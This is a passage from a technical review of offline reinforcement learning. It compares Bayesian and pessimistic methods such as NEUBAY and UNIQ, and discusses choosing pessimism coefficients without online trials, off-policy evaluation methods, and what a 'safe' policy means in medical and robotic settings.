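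The paper with the bandit experiment also states a theorem that Bayesian policies can beat worst-case ones by a provable margin when data are scarce or poorly matched to the best policy. But the proof's lower bound on loss applies to any fixed policy chosen from the data, so it does not show that a pessimistic policy is worse than another fixed policy.

### Approximating the posterior

Computing these policies exactly is impractical outside small problems. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that a learner cannot maintain an exact posterior over complex dynamics. APE-V, a method from Ghosh and colleagues, instead trains an ensemble of value functions, weights them equally at the start of each episode, and then shifts weight towards the members whose predictions match what happens.

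APE-V solved 79% of unfamiliar computer-generated mazes after training on 1,000 others, while a pessimistic version solved 75%. After training on 200, they solved 31% and 23%. APE-V's gains on the D4RL robot datasets were minor. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave an agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between. The D4RL version also trained each value function with SAC-N, a pessimistic method, so it did not test averaging alone.

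NEUBAY, the method that *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduces, follows the Bayesian objective more closely:

1. **Build the posterior.** It trains 128 neural networks to predict rewards and next states, then keeps the 100 that predict held-out records best. Each counts as an equally likely environment.
2. **Simulate.** It picks one network, starts from a recorded history, and runs the policy inside that network's predictions. It keeps the same network for the whole run, since the real environment would not change halfway through.
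3. **Cut off.** It stops the run when the 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
4. **Train with memory.** It trains the policy on recorded and simulated steps together, using a recurrent network that can remember the whole episode.

The long simulations control overestimation. After $H$ simulated steps, the learner's target for the value of the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

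where $\hat r$ is a simulated reward, and $\hat h$ and $\hat a$ are the simulated history and action. The last term, the learner's own value estimate, is the part most prone to overestimation. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

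Prediction errors accumulate over long simulations. NEUBAY rescales the signals inside each network to keep its predictions from growing out of control, and the cut-off limits the remaining errors.

### Is the cut-off a form of pessimism?

The cut-off, like an uncertainty penalty, depends on disagreement between models. It keeps simulated runs from continuing far beyond the data, but it does not lower the estimated value of the state where a run stops. The learner adds its usual value estimate there, as though the run had continued. MOReL, an earlier method from 2020, also acts on disagreement above a threshold, but it sends the agent to an artificial state with a large penalty.

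The effect of a stricter cut-off is also the opposite of a stricter penalty. On the 12 D4RL datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking robots, the average score changed as follows:

| Stop when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| The highest level in the data | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

Stricter cut-offs shortened the simulations, so the learner relied more on its own value estimates and overestimated more. A larger penalty would have lowered those estimates. The cut-off therefore limits how far the learner relies on the models, but it isn't pessimism in the sense of deliberately lowering values.

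NEUBAY as a whole is less clearly neutral. Its value targets use the lower of two estimates chosen at random from an ensemble of ten, which can cause mild underestimation. The developers consider this ordinary stabilisation because online methods do it too. They found that replacing this component with a standard algorithm, SAC, made little difference, but SAC usually takes the lower of two estimates too, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without that step.

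Long simulations can also work with a penalty. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that can simulate complete episodes. NEUBAY's developers report that very long simulations helped most under strong penalties and could hurt under light ones, so a cut-off matters more when the penalty is small or absent.

### Results on 33 datasets

The evaluation of NEUBAY used 33 datasets, grouped by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage. A method counted as among the best if its average was not significantly below the highest.

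| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This broadly matches the bandit, where averaging helps when the records lack the best action. But low-quality datasets don't necessarily have poor coverage, since three of them come from random behaviour, which tries many actions and can suit even a naive learner. NEUBAY also scored zero on three low-quality datasets for a robot hand, where most methods did badly.

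NEUBAY set the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Pessimistic methods still led on average. On the 12 D4RL datasets for running, hopping and walking, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and the best pessimistic method, VIPO, averaged 83.6. On nine similar datasets from NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and the best pessimistic method 73.3. The gap was widest on six datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, where NEUBAY averaged about 29 and the best pessimistic model-based method 64.9.

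NEUBAY's results also varied between training runs. On data from a partly trained walking robot, its record average of 106.4 had a standard deviation of 23 over six runs. The previous best was 95.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who has to deploy a single policy without testing it might prefer the method with the lower average, since they might not be able to tell in advance if a policy came from a bad run.

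Removing the policy's memory shows how much of its performance could come from adaptation. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On the four maze datasets where NEUBAY did not score near zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. For most of the simulated robots, a policy without memory trained on the same models did nearly as well or better. These experiments support long simulations more strongly than adaptation during use.

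### Adding a penalty back

NEUBAY was also tested with a penalty subtracted from the simulated rewards. The penalty was a coefficient times the models' disagreement, divided by the average disagreement in the dataset. The robot hand and maze columns leave out datasets where scores stayed near zero.

| Penalty coefficient | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Robot hand | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
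| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL robot datasets, small penalties barely changed the average score and large ones reduced it, but some datasets gained a lot from a penalty. On hopper-medium, which holds data from a partly trained hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. It raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on random data from the same robot, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. Each of these gains required a different penalty coefficient.

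The gain on hopper-medium alone would lift NEUBAY's D4RL average to 84.4, above VIPO's 83.6. But someone would have to know which datasets needed a penalty, and the developers had already tuned two other settings for each dataset by running trials in the true environment.

Hopper-medium has narrow coverage, and NEUBAY's developers suggest that its weakness on such data may come from an inaccurate posterior. If so, the penalty compensates for models that assign too much probability to good outcomes outside the data. An accurate posterior would not overstate that probability, so the Bayesian objective would need no separate correction.

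### Exploration and the prior

Whether to average depends first on whether the agent may explore during use. If the 100 pulls in the bandit were 100 patients and a reward meant survival, the ten-pull rule would lead to about five extra deaths if the unseen treatment worked 1% of the time, and would save about 17 lives if it worked 70% of the time. The first ten patients would bear the risk, and most of the benefit would go to the later ones. It would also matter whether the agent could learn from one patient to the next. NEUBAY adapts within an episode, so if an episode is one patient's stay, it starts again with the next patient. Exploration also carries more risk when its harm can't be undone, since a doctor can stop a drug that lowers blood pressure but cannot reverse a death.

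Ni and colleagues accept that caution suits high-stakes deployment and that adaptive policies may still need some of it, but they object to policies so narrow that they cannot improve later. The NEUBAY paper likewise suggests restoring a penalty where safety is critical. The two approaches can also be combined. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conservative offline policy and improves its decisions by planning with a belief that is updated during deployment.

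The other issue is whether to trust the prior where there are no data. In the earlier bandit with 1,000 actions, the good action has 10,000 trials and each bad one has a single trial. A Bayesian learner that starts by treating all payout probabilities as equally likely values a bad action at 0.67 if its one trial succeeded. It still picks the good action, which it values at 0.99, so here the prior has the same effect as a penalty. But if the good action paid only 60% of the time, the learner would pick a bad one, expecting 0.67 on average and receiving 0.01.

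A better prior would let the learner generalise across actions. Only about ten of the 999 single trials succeed, which suggests that such actions have low success rates and that a single success is probably luck. This reasoning is much weaker for an action unlike any in the records, such as the first drug of a new class.

The prior is harder to inspect with neural networks. NEUBAY's networks start from different random weights, and their predictions away from the data depend on those weights and on how the networks extrapolate. In the two-armed bandit, the predictions for the unseen arm happened to fall both above and below the known arm's value. Larger ensembles include more possibilities, and the average D4RL score rose from 65.9 with 5 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. But if every network makes the same mistake, the agent has no correct hypothesis to move towards. Ni and colleagues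 propose taking the prior from a large model trained on many kinds of environment, which would help only if the new environment resembles those.

Pessimists also rely on beliefs about what the data leave out. Buckman and colleagues defend penalties partly by arguing that good policies are rare, and a Bayesian learner can put that belief directly into its prior. If it believed that fewer than one in seven unseen arms gave a reward 70% of the time and the rest did so 30% of the time, it would expect the ten-pull rule to collect less reward on average than the known arm. Choosing between the two, it would stay with the known arm, as the pessimist does.

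## Choosing the amount of pessimism from the data alone

Most published results depend on choosing a penalty coefficient by trying several in the environment. Buckman and colleagues objected that this breaks the offline rule. The alternative is to train a policy with each coefficient and choose among the policies using only the data.

### Tuning hidden in published results

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) observes that most papers on offline learning report results from their best settings, which they found by running policies in the environment. The developers of conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, built it on algorithms that others had already tuned online for the same environments, then tuned its step size by the learned policy's true performance. Buckman and colleagues chose the penalty in their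 grid experiments by manual search.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tunes two of NEUBAY's settings in the true environment and describes this as common practice, which the competing methods also follow. The settings are the learning rate of the policy's memory and the share of training data that is recorded rather than simulated. Neither is a penalty, but the paper explains that a low learning rate curbs overestimation and that a large share of recorded data limits trust in the models. Tuning them in the true environment therefore sets how cautious NEUBAY is, even though it has no pessimism coefficient.

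This kind of tuning can raise a reported score considerably. If a developer tries 16 settings, and the true scores of the resulting policies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best policy will on average score about 18 points above the mean. That policy does achieve its score, but someone without access to the environment wouldn't know which setting produces it.

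Two recent audits show how much tuning affects comparisons. Jackson and colleagues distinguish strict offline learning, where a developer trains one policy and deploys it, from training a set of policies and choosing among them by online trials. Many papers implicitly do the latter. Jackson and colleagues also object to giving a method different settings, or a different range of settings, for each task, because this amounts to proposing a new method each time.

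In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. On the 49 datasets where they could compare their tuned policies with runs using the original authors' recommended settings, tuning raised scores substantially and changed the algorithms' ranking. For example, implicit Q-learning (IQL) overtook an older method called BCQ. Plain imitation also became much more competitive than in earlier comparisons.

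A partial remedy is to use the same settings for a whole family of tasks. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) does this because it considers tuning on each dataset overly optimistic for practical use. It takes its main settings from IQL and a related method, IDQL. But Liu and colleagues list IQL among the methods whose developers tuned in the environment, so the paper's results still benefit from earlier online trials. A hospital with a new kind of problem would have no such settings to reuse.

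### Estimating a policy's value without running it

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of a policy from data that another policy produced. *Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, where trajectory $i$ has total reward $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t^i\,|\,s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\,|\,s_t^i)}$$

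where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The estimate is right on average if $\pi_b$ is known and sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ takes. In a hospital, $\pi_b$ has to be estimated too.

The trouble is its variance. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments by a coin toss at each of ten steps, and the new policy always gives the first. A patient who received the first treatment every time gets a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and every other patient gets zero. Suppose also that all patients survive whatever happens, so that the policy's true value is 1. With 1,000 patients, the estimates are:

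| Patients who match the policy | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 1.02 |
| Two or more | 26% | 2.05 or higher |

The outcomes don't vary here, so the weights cause all of the error. The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the vasopressin study, stays lasted up to 120 hours. If doctors chose the rule's action with 95% probability every hour, only about one patient in 470 would match the rule for 120 hours. Even if all 3,608 training patients stayed that long, about eight would match.

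*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. In the example, it gives exactly 1 whenever at least one patient matches. However, it introduces some bias, which is extreme in small samples. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) notes that with a single trajectory the estimate equals that trajectory's reward, whatever policy is being evaluated.

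*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying weights. It learns values backwards, as a naive learner does, but keeps the policy fixed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \text{average of } r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

In the coin-toss example, if a patient's condition doesn't depend on earlier treatments, then at each step FQE can use the roughly 500 patients who received the first treatment at that step, whatever they received at other steps. FQE doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it doesn't favour overestimated actions at every step. But if the policy takes an action that is absent from the data, $Q(s', \pi(s'))$ is an extrapolation, as it is in naive learning.

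FQE also has its own settings, such as the size of its neural network. Zhang and Jiang, in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), call this a "chicken-and-egg situation", because tuning the learner requires first tuning the evaluator. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the common settings for off-policy evaluation themselves came from online tuning.

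### Why the highest estimate cannot choose the coefficient

Even a perfectly tuned evaluator can't choose the coefficient if it uses the same estimates as the learner. Let $\hat v^\pi$ be the naive estimate of a policy's value and $\mu^\pi$ its uncertainty, and let $\pi_\alpha$ be the policy that maximises $\hat v^\pi - \alpha\mu^\pi$. There are three natural ways to score the candidates $\pi_\alpha$:

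- **By the naive estimate.** The policy trained with $\alpha = 0$ always has the highest score, because it maximises exactly this quantity.
- **By the learner's own lowered estimate.** The highest value of $\hat v^\pi - \alpha\mu^\pi$ falls or stays level as $\alpha$ rises, so the smallest coefficient again wins.
- **By an estimate with a fixed penalty, $\hat v^\pi - \alpha_0\mu^\pi$.** The winner is the policy trained with $\alpha = \alpha_0$, so the choice of $\alpha_0$ has already decided the result.

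In the earlier example with three actions, scoring by the naive estimate would select a coefficient of zero and the action whose estimate was high by luck. Evaluating on the training data therefore either undoes the penalty or hides the choice of coefficient inside the evaluator.

Separate validation data help because a policy that looked good by luck in one half of the data will probably look worse in the other. Some selection bias remains because the developer still picks the highest of several noisy estimates, but the choice is now among perhaps ten candidates instead of every possible policy. Validation data can't help where they contain no records. In the bandit with 1,000 actions, each bad action has a single trial. If one of those trials falls in the training half and succeeds, the learner may choose that action, and the validation half will contain no evidence against it.

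### Earlier selection methods

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) reported one of the first large tests. For each of ten simulated control tasks, the researchers trained 256 policies with three algorithms, estimated every policy's value offline, and then ran each policy for 100 episodes to learn its true value. One algorithm imitated the recorded actions, another imitated them but favoured those with high estimated value, and the third, D4PG, maximised its value estimates with no restraint.

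The algorithms' own estimates were too high on every task, and D4PG's were the worst. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies looked best by these estimates but performed worst. Re-estimating the values with FQE greatly reduced the errors, even on the same data, and Paine and colleagues concluded that they could reliably pick policies close to the best. FQE worked better for policies that stayed close to the behaviour policy. It is therefore least dependable for deciding whether the penalty can safely be smaller, which is the decision that matters most here.

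#### Comparing Bellman errors

Another approach checks how closely a learner's value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which the best policy's values satisfy exactly. A developer might choose the candidate with the smallest squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in the data, but random outcomes make this comparison misleading.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays 0, and there is no discounting. Compare a correct value function with a wrong one:

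| | Value of the action | Value of the good state | Value of the bad state | Squared error per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The correct values have twice the error of the wrong ones, because a true value of 0.5 never matches a single outcome of 0 or 1. More data would not change this.

Zhang and Jiang turned an earlier theoretical solution, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), into a practical method. For each pair of candidates, BVFT groups records that have nearly equal values under both. It then averages the outcomes within each group, so that chance differences cancel, and compares the average with the candidate's own value. A candidate's score is its worst result against any other candidate. BVFT automatically chooses how finely to group the records, so the user has nothing to tune.

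On five Atari games, BVFT picked good policies, sometimes with a twentieth of the data that FQE needed. Zhang and Jiang also tested picking the candidate with the highest average value estimate. This rule worked well on some tasks but failed badly on others. It would be justified if every estimate were below the true value, as pessimistic methods intend. But the results were similarly mixed when the candidates came from CQL, which is pessimistic, and Zhang and Jiang warn that a network that cannot represent the true values may not give underestimates.

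#### Splitting the data repeatedly

Nie and colleagues focus on small datasets, where the result can depend on which records are used for training and which for evaluation. Suppose only two of 200 recorded patients did well. A random split into halves puts both in the same half about 50% of the time, which leaves no successes in either the training data or the evaluation data. The chance that this happens in all five of five independent splits is about 3%.

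Their method trains every combination of algorithm and settings on half of the data and evaluates it on the other half. It repeats this with several random splits, picks the combination with the highest average estimate, and retrains it on the whole dataset. In simulated sepsis treatment, the policies that each selection method chose earned these average returns:

| Selection method | 200 patients | 1,000 patients, with some information hidden |
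|---|---|---|
| Two-fold cross-validation | −10.26 | 0.74 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −20.32 | −1.92 |
| Two random splits | −13.01 | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | −7.85 | 6.75 |
| Best candidate | −1.94 | 7.86 |

Five-fold cross-validation did badly because it leaves only a fifth of the data for each evaluation. Repeated splitting keeps half for evaluation each time, but it reduces only the effect of chance in how the data are split. If the whole dataset lacks records of an action, every split lacks them too. The method also gives no reliable value estimate for the final policy, because it has used all the data for training.

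Retraining on twice as much data can also change how cautious the policy should be. With a proximal penalty, a coefficient that suited half of the data may make the policy too cautious once it trains on all of it.

### When selection can work

Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, picking the best of a few policies is no easier than estimating the value of each. They showed how to turn any reliable selection method into an evaluation method.

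Suppose a policy is worth between 0 and 100 points. Add a choice at the start between taking a fixed reward of 50 and following the policy, and use the selection method to decide which is better. If it picks the policy, the value is probably above 50, so the next comparison uses a reward of 75. Otherwise, it uses 25. Seven comparisons narrow the value to a range of less than 1 point. They need no new records, because the added choice has a known reward. So if evaluation needs a huge dataset, reliable selection must need one too.

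The known limits for evaluation then apply to selection. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, any method that selects a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate with high probability needs, up to logarithms and constants, at least

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case. With two actions and 20 steps, $A^{H-1}$ is 524,288. Some cases are much easier. If all the candidates are equally good, for instance, any choice is right even when their value is hard to estimate.

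Efficient selection therefore requires further assumptions. FQE assumes that the data cover every candidate policy and that the network can represent the values. The coverage requirement partly cancels an advantage of pessimism, which is that a pessimistic learner needs good coverage of only one good policy. A developer who uses FQE to choose the learner's coefficient also needs good coverage of the policies trained with coefficients that were too small, which are the most likely to take actions that the data don't cover.

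Some algorithms have guarantees that hold for any pessimism coefficient, but Liu and colleagues note that these methods usually have other settings to tune.

#### A selection method that can tune itself

Liu and colleagues propose *Identifiable Bellman Error Selection* (IBES), which removes the effect of random outcomes from the Bellman error. For each record, it computes the difference

$$\delta = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

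and trains a second function $g(s,a)$ to predict it. The candidate's score is the average of $2g\delta - g^2$, and the lowest score wins.

In the example with the good and bad states, the correct values give differences of +0.5 and −0.5 at the first step. These average zero and which one occurs is unpredictable, so $g$ and the score are both 0. The wrong values always give a difference of +0.25 in the good state and −0.25 in the bad state. These differences are predictable, so $g$ equals $\delta$ and each of these records adds 0.0625 to the score. IBES now ranks the correct values first.

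Predicting $\delta$ is an ordinary regression problem with fixed answers. The developer can therefore choose the size of the second network by its errors on held-out records, which isn't possible for FQE. In return, IBES makes stronger demands on the data and on the candidates:

| Method | What the data must cover | What the candidates must include |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Every action the candidates take | Nothing further |
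| FQE | Every candidate policy | Nothing further |
| IBES | Every candidate policy and the best policy | A value function with a small Bellman error |
| BVFT | More than IBES requires | The true values of the best policy, at least approximately |

The last requirement limits what more data can achieve. If the smallest Bellman error among the candidates is $\varepsilon_{sub}$, the error in estimating it is $\varepsilon_{est}$ and the coverage coefficient is $C$, the loss is at most

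$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{sub} + \varepsilon_{est})}$$

With ten steps, a coefficient of 4 and an $\varepsilon_{sub}$ of 0.01, the limit is 4 points even with unlimited data. Selecting by Bellman error can also reject a perfect policy. A candidate whose values are all 100 times too large still ranks the actions correctly, but its Bellman error is enormous. A pessimism penalty makes the values wrong by design, so a heavily penalised learner may choose the right actions and still fail this test.

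#### The Atari test

On two simple control tasks and their randomised versions, IBES often did better than FQE when data were scarce. Using FQE to choose ten candidates and IBES to choose one of them worked best. FQE failed mainly by greatly overestimating a single candidate, while IBES sometimes chose a value function that had the smallest Bellman error but produced a poor policy.

Liu and colleagues then used standard Atari data, where they could not control the coverage. They took a million recorded steps from each of two games, Breakout and Seaquest, and used half to train CQL with different penalty coefficients and training lengths, and the other half to select a policy. None of FQE, IBES or the combination consistently beat choosing at random, which on average fell short of the best candidate by 40% to 70% of the gap between the best and worst.

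A related check compared FQE's estimates with true performance for 90 CQL policies. The rank correlation was 0.12 in Seaquest and 0.02 in Breakout. If there are no ties, this means FQE ordered a random pair of policies correctly about 56% of the time in Seaquest and about 51% in Breakout.

These results are much less encouraging than those of Paine and colleagues. The tasks differ, and Paine and colleagues' candidates came from very different algorithms, which may have made the good ones easier to recognise. The Atari test did not include BVFT, but on three of the four simpler tasks Liu and colleagues found it no better than the raw squared error, whereas Zhang and Jiang had found it far better almost everywhere. A selection method that works on one group of candidates may therefore fail on another, and an offline developer can't easily tell which case applies.

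### Penalties that adapt to the state

Some methods try to make the choice less important by adjusting pessimism to each state. UNIQ, which Upadhyay introduced in 2026, makes IQL more pessimistic by lowering its expectile where an ensemble of value networks disagrees.

To decide how much disagreement is a lot, UNIQ uses *conformal prediction*, a way of setting thresholds from held-out data. It sets aside 20% of the recorded steps and measures how far the networks' values are from satisfying the Bellman equation on each:

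$$\text{residual} = \big|\,r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)\,\big|$$

where $\bar V$ is the networks' average. The threshold $\hat q$ is roughly the 90th percentile of these residuals. UNIQ divides the disagreement in each state by $\hat q$ to get a score $u(s)$. In its usual configuration, the expectile is 0.87 when $u$ is 0.5, 0.70 when $u$ is 1, and 0.50 when $u$ is 2.

With 99 held-out residuals, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest, and a new residual will be at or below it with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the residuals' distribution, but it requires the new step to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same dataset.

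This guarantee is much weaker than a lower confidence bound on a policy's value:

- **It concerns residuals, not values.** If every value is 50 points too high and the discount factor is 0.99, each residual changes by at most 0.5, so a small residual can hide a very large overestimate.
- **It is an average over the data.** If 5% of the records come from an unusual group of patients, every residual in that group could exceed the threshold while the 90% guarantee still held.
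- **It does not cover the ensemble's disagreement.** Upadhyay argues that disagreement and residuals tend to rise together, but the theorem applies only to residuals. The paper accepts that $\hat q$ sets a scale and does not give a guarantee for each state.

The guarantee also fails for actions absent from the data. A new policy reaches different states and takes different actions, so its steps are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. Upadhyay mentions a version of conformal prediction that reweights the held-out data to match a new distribution. The weights are probability ratios, like the coverage ratio, and are infinite for an action nobody took. UNIQ's score depends only on the state, so a common treatment and an untried one get the same score in the same state. UNIQ relies on IQL's training on recorded actions, rather than calibration, to avoid the untried one.

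Random outcomes can even make UNIQ less pessimistic. They increase the residuals, which raises $\hat q$ and lowers $u$ for the same amount of disagreement.

UNIQ's adaptive penalty still needs tuning through a global coefficient, $\kappa$, which multiplies the disagreement subtracted from the value targets. The main text describes choosing $\kappa$ for each task from returns in held-out data, but those returns come from the policy that collected the data. The appendix instead bases the choice on benchmark scores. On replay data from the hopping robot, the score was 58.1 with $\kappa = 0$ and 13.7 with $\kappa = 1$, and UNIQ's final setting for that dataset is 0.

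On nine robot datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 and IQL 81.6. The experiments do not show that calibration caused the improvement. Upadhyay reports that removing it cut the score on the hopping robot's replay data from 59.3 to 16.1, but the higher figure used a $\kappa$ of 0 and the lower one a $\kappa$ of 1. With $\kappa$ at 1 throughout, the scores were:

| Version | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, replay | Walker2d, medium | Average |
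|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and calibrated | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| Adaptive, not calibrated | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 45.2 |
| Fixed expectile | 45.3 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 49.1 |

Each score comes from one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Calibration helped on three datasets, but the version with a fixed expectile had the highest average score.

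Count-based penalties, such as the one in pessimistic value iteration, already adapt to the data in a similar way. This determines how the penalty varies between states, but the developer still has to set its overall size.

### What a few online trials would add

A small number of trials could resolve some of the uncertainty left by the data. Suppose a hospital tested two policies on five patients each and chose the one with more survivors, tossing a coin if they tied. If the policies had survival rates of 60% and 10%, the hospital would choose the better one about 96% of the time. If the rates were 70% and 60%, it would do so only about 75% of the time even with 20 patients per policy, and about 93% of the time with 100.

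A small budget of trials could therefore rule out coefficients that are dangerously small, but would rarely find the best one. This is still useful, because too little pessimism can make a policy collapse, while a little too much often lowers its score by only a few points.

Offline evaluation can make better use of the trials by narrowing the candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest that FQE usually produces a shortlist that contains a strong policy, even when the policy it ranks first is bad. Paine and colleagues measure this with *regret at k*, the gap in performance between the best policy overall and the best of the $k$ policies with the highest estimates. This gap is how much a developer would lose by testing only those $k$.

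Jackson and colleagues propose reporting results for a stated number of trials. Their procedure repeatedly draws eight policies from those a method has trained and uses a bandit algorithm to choose which to try next. Each trial reveals the reward from one episode, as it would in practice, not the policy's exact value. The resulting curve shows how good the chosen policy is after any number of trials, so a hospital that could run only ten can use the result for ten, and a robotics laboratory that could run thousands can use a later point on the curve.

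*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared online tuning by a bandit algorithm with its own method, TOReL, which chooses settings from the dataset alone. The bandit needed a significant amount of interaction with the environment to find good settings reliably. TOReL did particularly well at tuning ReBRAC, a method that keeps its policy close to the data.

Trials used to choose a policy also leave fewer for improving it. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier selection methods ignore this trade-off, and proposes selecting and fine-tuning policies together within one limited budget.

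The best amount of pessimism may also depend on the task the policy faces once deployed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies that ranged from maximising predicted reward to minimising uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. Its method, HiP3, keeps a pool of these policies and uses online results to choose among them at each step, so the developer doesn't have to fix one level of pessimism before deployment.

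## What a safe policy means when it cannot be tested

A developer who cannot find the best amount of pessimism might settle for an amount that is safe. Papers on offline learning use the word "safe" for at least three different properties:

- **Guaranteed value.** The policy's value has a high lower bound. Buckman and colleagues aim for this when they recommend the policy with the best worst-case guarantee on its expected return.
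- **Safe improvement.** With a stated probability, the policy is no worse than the *baseline policy*, the one already in use, or is worse by no more than a small stated amount.
- **Catastrophe avoidance.** While the policy is in use, the chance of a disaster stays below a stated limit.

Suppose a hospital's current treatment earns 6 points for every patient. A new treatment earns 8 points for 99% of patients, but the other 1% have a fatal reaction and score −20, the penalty for a death in the vasopressin study. The new treatment averages 7.72 points. If 10,000 patient records show this average, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.34 at a 5% failure probability, so the lower bound on the true average is 7.38.

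| Property | Requirement | New treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value | Lower bound of at least 7 | 7.38 | Passes |
| Safe improvement | Lower bound above the current 6 | 7.38 | Passes |
| Catastrophe avoidance | Fatal reactions in at most 1 patient in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Fails |

An uncertainty penalty does not prevent this failure, because the penalty shrinks as records accumulate while the rate of fatal reactions stays the same. The developer could instead subtract more points for a death. If each death subtracted more than 192 points, the new treatment's average would fall below 6. The estimate would then depend heavily on a rare event, and a sample of 200 patients has a 13% chance of containing no fatal reactions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 records with no fatal reactions.

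### Testing a policy before it replaces the baseline

Most work on safety in offline learning concerns safe improvement, which a developer can check with a statistical test. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum value and an error probability $\delta$. The probability that their algorithm returns a policy worth less than the minimum is at most $\delta$. The algorithm uses one part of the data to propose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, with a method from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015).

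*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a test of this kind to self-driving cars and writes it as a replacement rule:

$$\pi_{new} = \begin{cases} \pi_{can} & \text{if } \hat v_{-}(\pi_{can}, \delta) > \hat v(\pi_{cur}) \\ \pi_{cur} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v_{-}$ is the lower bound for the candidate policy and $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the current one. The rule treats $\hat v$ as exact. If $\hat v$ is too low by chance, the test becomes too easy to pass and the true error probability can exceed $\delta$.

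The test needs more data as the number of decisions grows. Suppose 60% of patients survive under the current policy, and 70% survived among those whose doctors happened to follow the new one. With a single decision and a 5% error probability, 150 such patients are enough to approve the new policy using Hoeffding's inequality. With ten decisions that doctors make by coin toss, importance weights reach 1,024, and the same inequality would require records of about 157 million patients. Thomas and colleagues use a sharper inequality designed for such weights, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that it still needs too much data for fields such as robotics.

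A less demanding alternative is to resample the records many times and see how much the estimate varies, as the driving paper does. The resulting bound is only approximate, and it can't account for a disaster that is missing from the records, because resampling only reuses outcomes already observed.

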